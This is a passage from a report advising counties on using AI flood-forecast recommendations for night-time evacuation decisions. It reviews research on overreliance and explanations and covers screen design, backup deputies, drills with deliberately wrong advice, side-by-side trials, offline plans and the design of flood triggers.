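Participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They saw the grades and background of 15 real students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 11 students and the wrong answer for four. Half the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the other half had to submit their own answer first. Within each half, some also saw an explanation that highlighted the three facts that best supported the prediction. Nobody learned during the task whether an answer was right.

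Deciding before seeing the AI's advice increased overreliance, raising the odds of accepting wrong advice to about 1.6 times those of people who saw it immediately. If 50% of people would normally accept a piece of wrong advice, about 61% would accept it after deciding first. People who decided first were right 67% of the time before they saw the AI's answer. Across all groups, final accuracy was 73%, the same as the AI's alone.

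Two earlier experiments described by Spillner and colleagues found the opposite. In one, by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), deciding first reduced overreliance more than explanations did. In the other, veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often. The student task was unfamiliar to some participants and had no real stakes, while the radiologists, as experts, may have had more reason to defend their first answer. No one has shown whether emergency managers would behave more like the students or the radiologists.

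A county therefore shouldn't rely on a "decide first" screen as a safeguard. It may still be worth asking the duty officer to note what reports they have had from the river before they open the recommendation. That takes a few seconds and records what they knew from outside the tool.

#### Do explanations help?

In the student experiment, explanations did not significantly change overreliance. They slightly raised stated trust in the AI among people who decided first and slightly lowered it among the rest. But stated trust was only weakly related to how often people followed the advice, so a county can't judge an explanation by whether staff like it.

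Other experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations help. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. Narrative explanations from language models had a similar effect in the 2026 experiment described earlier. In five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone.

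An explanation is useful if it helps someone find a mistake quickly, which probably accounts for many of the conflicting results about explanations. "The upstream gauge rose two feet in 15 minutes" is useful because the duty officer can look at the gauge. Nobody can check "Soil moisture contributed 40% to this forecast" at 1:30 in the morning, so it may only make the forecast sound more authoritative.

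### What to show an official with five minutes

An official with five minutes can use a few facts that each suggest something to check. For the invented county, the screen might show:

| Item | Example | What the official can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and deadline | Evacuate the riverside zone. Send by 1:41 a.m. | See how much time is left |
| Confidence | 30% chance of flooding (range 15% to 45%). County trigger: 15% | See whether the whole range is at or above the trigger |
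| Age of the data | Upstream gauge: 8 minutes. Bridge sensor: 2 hours, OUT OF DATE | Phone someone at the bridge |
| What would change the advice | Wait if the upstream gauge is below 6 feet at the next reading | Look for that reading |

The official could spend one minute reading the screen, three on a call to the bridge and one on the decision. If nobody at the bridge answers, the official should act on the probability already shown, because the deadline is fixed. The screen should also express the probability as "30 out of 100 nights like this one", since emergency managers respond differently to the same risk when it is worded differently.

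The last item is the least common on today's screens but may be the most useful, because it shows the official which single fact matters most. It also shows when no likely reading would change the advice and waiting is therefore pointless. No experiment seems to have tested such a screen with officials deciding whether to order an evacuation, so a county should try it in drills first.

### Preparing people, tools and backups

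Kerr County's second July flood, in 2026, gives some reason to think preparation helps. New sirens sounded, the county sent four phone alerts and the city of Kerrville sent one, according to ABC News' *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems* (2026). Two deaths had been confirmed across the region at the time, compared with more than 100 the year before. But the lower death toll can't be credited to the sirens alone, because the storms were different and people were more frightened in 2026. Most of the 2025 rain fell in three hours at night on a small area, while the 2026 rain came in several rounds over days (Martinez, Foxhall and Ashby, *Key differences spared Texas lives in second straight July flood*, 2026).

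#### Deputies at night

Texas now requires communities with flood sirens to name a primary and a backup administrator, and the Water Development Board recommends a third. If each of three people answers the phone on 80% of nights, independently of the others, at least one will answer on 99.2% of nights. Their chances are not independent if all three rely on the same phone mast, so at least one backup needs a radio or a landline.

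The call list should say how long to wait before trying the next person, and five minutes is long enough. The plan also has to give each deputy the same power to confirm an order as the person they replace, or the deputy will have to call someone else. The Water Development Board recommends letting authorised fire and police staff sound the sirens too. Such a rule could have helped Kerr County's dispatcher at 4:22 a.m. on the night of the 2025 flood.

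#### Drills that include wrong advice

Huang, van Werkhoven and DeBree (2026) designed a suitable drill, *In Their Shoes*, for a hydrology conference. It is set in Hanalei, a Hawaiian town with one road out, where rain runs off steep mountains into the river almost at once. Some players act as forecasters and others as emergency managers. At each decision point they have four to six minutes to choose whether to close the bridge, prepare an evacuation or carry one out. Some forecasts are missing, and surprise cards add new information. Players write down what drew their attention, what they wished they knew and how sure they were.

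A county could add an AI recommendation to each round of a drill and make some of the recommendations wrong. In one round the tool might advise waiting because a gauge is stuck at a low reading. In another it might send residents over a flooded bridge. Most of the advice should be right, or players will learn to reject it. At least one drill should start with an unexpected phone call at night, because a daytime drill can't test whether the person called will wake up.

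#### Running the tool beside normal practice

Before relying on a tool, a county should run it for at least one flood season while officials decide as usual, without seeing its output. Otherwise the output will influence them, and the county won't know how well they decide without it. Staff should save every forecast, including those that raised no alarm, and compare them with what the river did.

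One season may contain no serious flood, so the county should also replay past storms. The vendor must leave those storms out of the model's training data, or the results will overstate the model's accuracy. Aspen Digital's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026) includes plans for pilot projects with emergency managers, who listed overreliance and accuracy among their worries. Side-by-side trials would address both of these worries.

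#### Without power or internet

Most AI products for disasters need a constant connection, so the county needs a paper version of the plan. One card can list the height on the painted gauge board that calls for an evacuation, the streets to clear, the safe route, the wording of the message and the names of the people authorized to give the order. Deputies can then use radios and loudspeakers and knock on doors.

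A county needs several warning channels even when all its equipment works. Kerr County's sirens have solar panels and batteries. According to the Upper Guadalupe River Authority's *Flood Warning System Frequently Asked Questions*, they will be tested silently every day and audibly every month. But sirens mainly reach people outdoors, and phones don't reach everyone indoors. In the 2026 flood, a woman in Batesville with her phone on do-not-disturb woke only after a friend had called five or six times.

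#### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from trigger to decision | Median and longest time, in drills and real events | An average can hide the night when nobody answered |
| Overrides | How often staff depart from the advice, and how often they turn out to be right | A target of zero would reward blind acceptance |
| False alarms | Share of orders that no flood follows | A low share may mean the county waits too long |
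| Missed events | Floods for which no order went out by the latest safe time | The tool's own alarms won't reveal them, so staff need gauge records and residents' reports |

The county has to judge false alarms and missed events together. The Water Development Board's sample policy suspends automatic siren activation after three false alarms in 12 months. That may suit a siren that responds to a gauge, but it would be too strict for an evacuation trigger based on a forecast. Suppose a flood follows 20% of the times the forecast reaches the trigger, which is good enough to justify evacuating for a moderate flood. If the forecast reaches the trigger four times in a year, there is an 82% chance of at least three false alarms, so the county would probably suspend a trigger that was working as intended.

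### Does a trigger only move the decision to people who can't see the flood?

Critics can fairly object that agreeing on a trigger in advance only moves the hard decision to an earlier meeting, before anyone can see what the river is doing. The person watching the river during the flood is then left to confirm a decision that has already been made.

GiveDirectly ran into this problem in Mozambique in 2023. As Cyclone Freddy approached for the second time, forecasts of a rising river triggered payments of $225 each to 4,183 people in 11 villages. GiveDirectly reports that severe floods never reached those villages but did reach some nearby ones where it had registered nobody. Staff had better information than the planners and could tell that the storm would hit hardest farther north, but they couldn't pay people there.

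The objection is strongest against plans like this one, which leave no room to depart from them, and weaker against deciding early in general. How many false alarms a county will accept to avoid one missed flood is a question of values, and the answer shouldn't depend on who is tired or frightened that night. Planners also have advantages the duty officer lacks, such as time, past flood records and residents who can explain which road floods first. But the duty officer should be free to depart from the plan when judging which streets are in danger that night.

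The standing order should therefore let the duty officer add a neighbouring zone, change the route, or hold the evacuation order for a stated reason. It should also let them act before the forecast reaches the trigger. Otherwise, an officer who hears from a firefighter that water is entering houses may wait because the forecast is at 12% and the trigger is 15%. Planners can also foresee some differences between nights, so a county with summer camps could set a lower trigger for holiday weekends, when hundreds of visitors are asleep by the river.

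If the threshold was too high, the county judge then has to explain why they chose it. If it was right but the duty officer ignored a call from the bridge, the officer has to explain why. This works only if the judge in office has adopted the trigger, so the plan should expire every year before flood season and need a new signature. A newly elected judge would then have to read the threshold and either sign it or propose another before the first storm.
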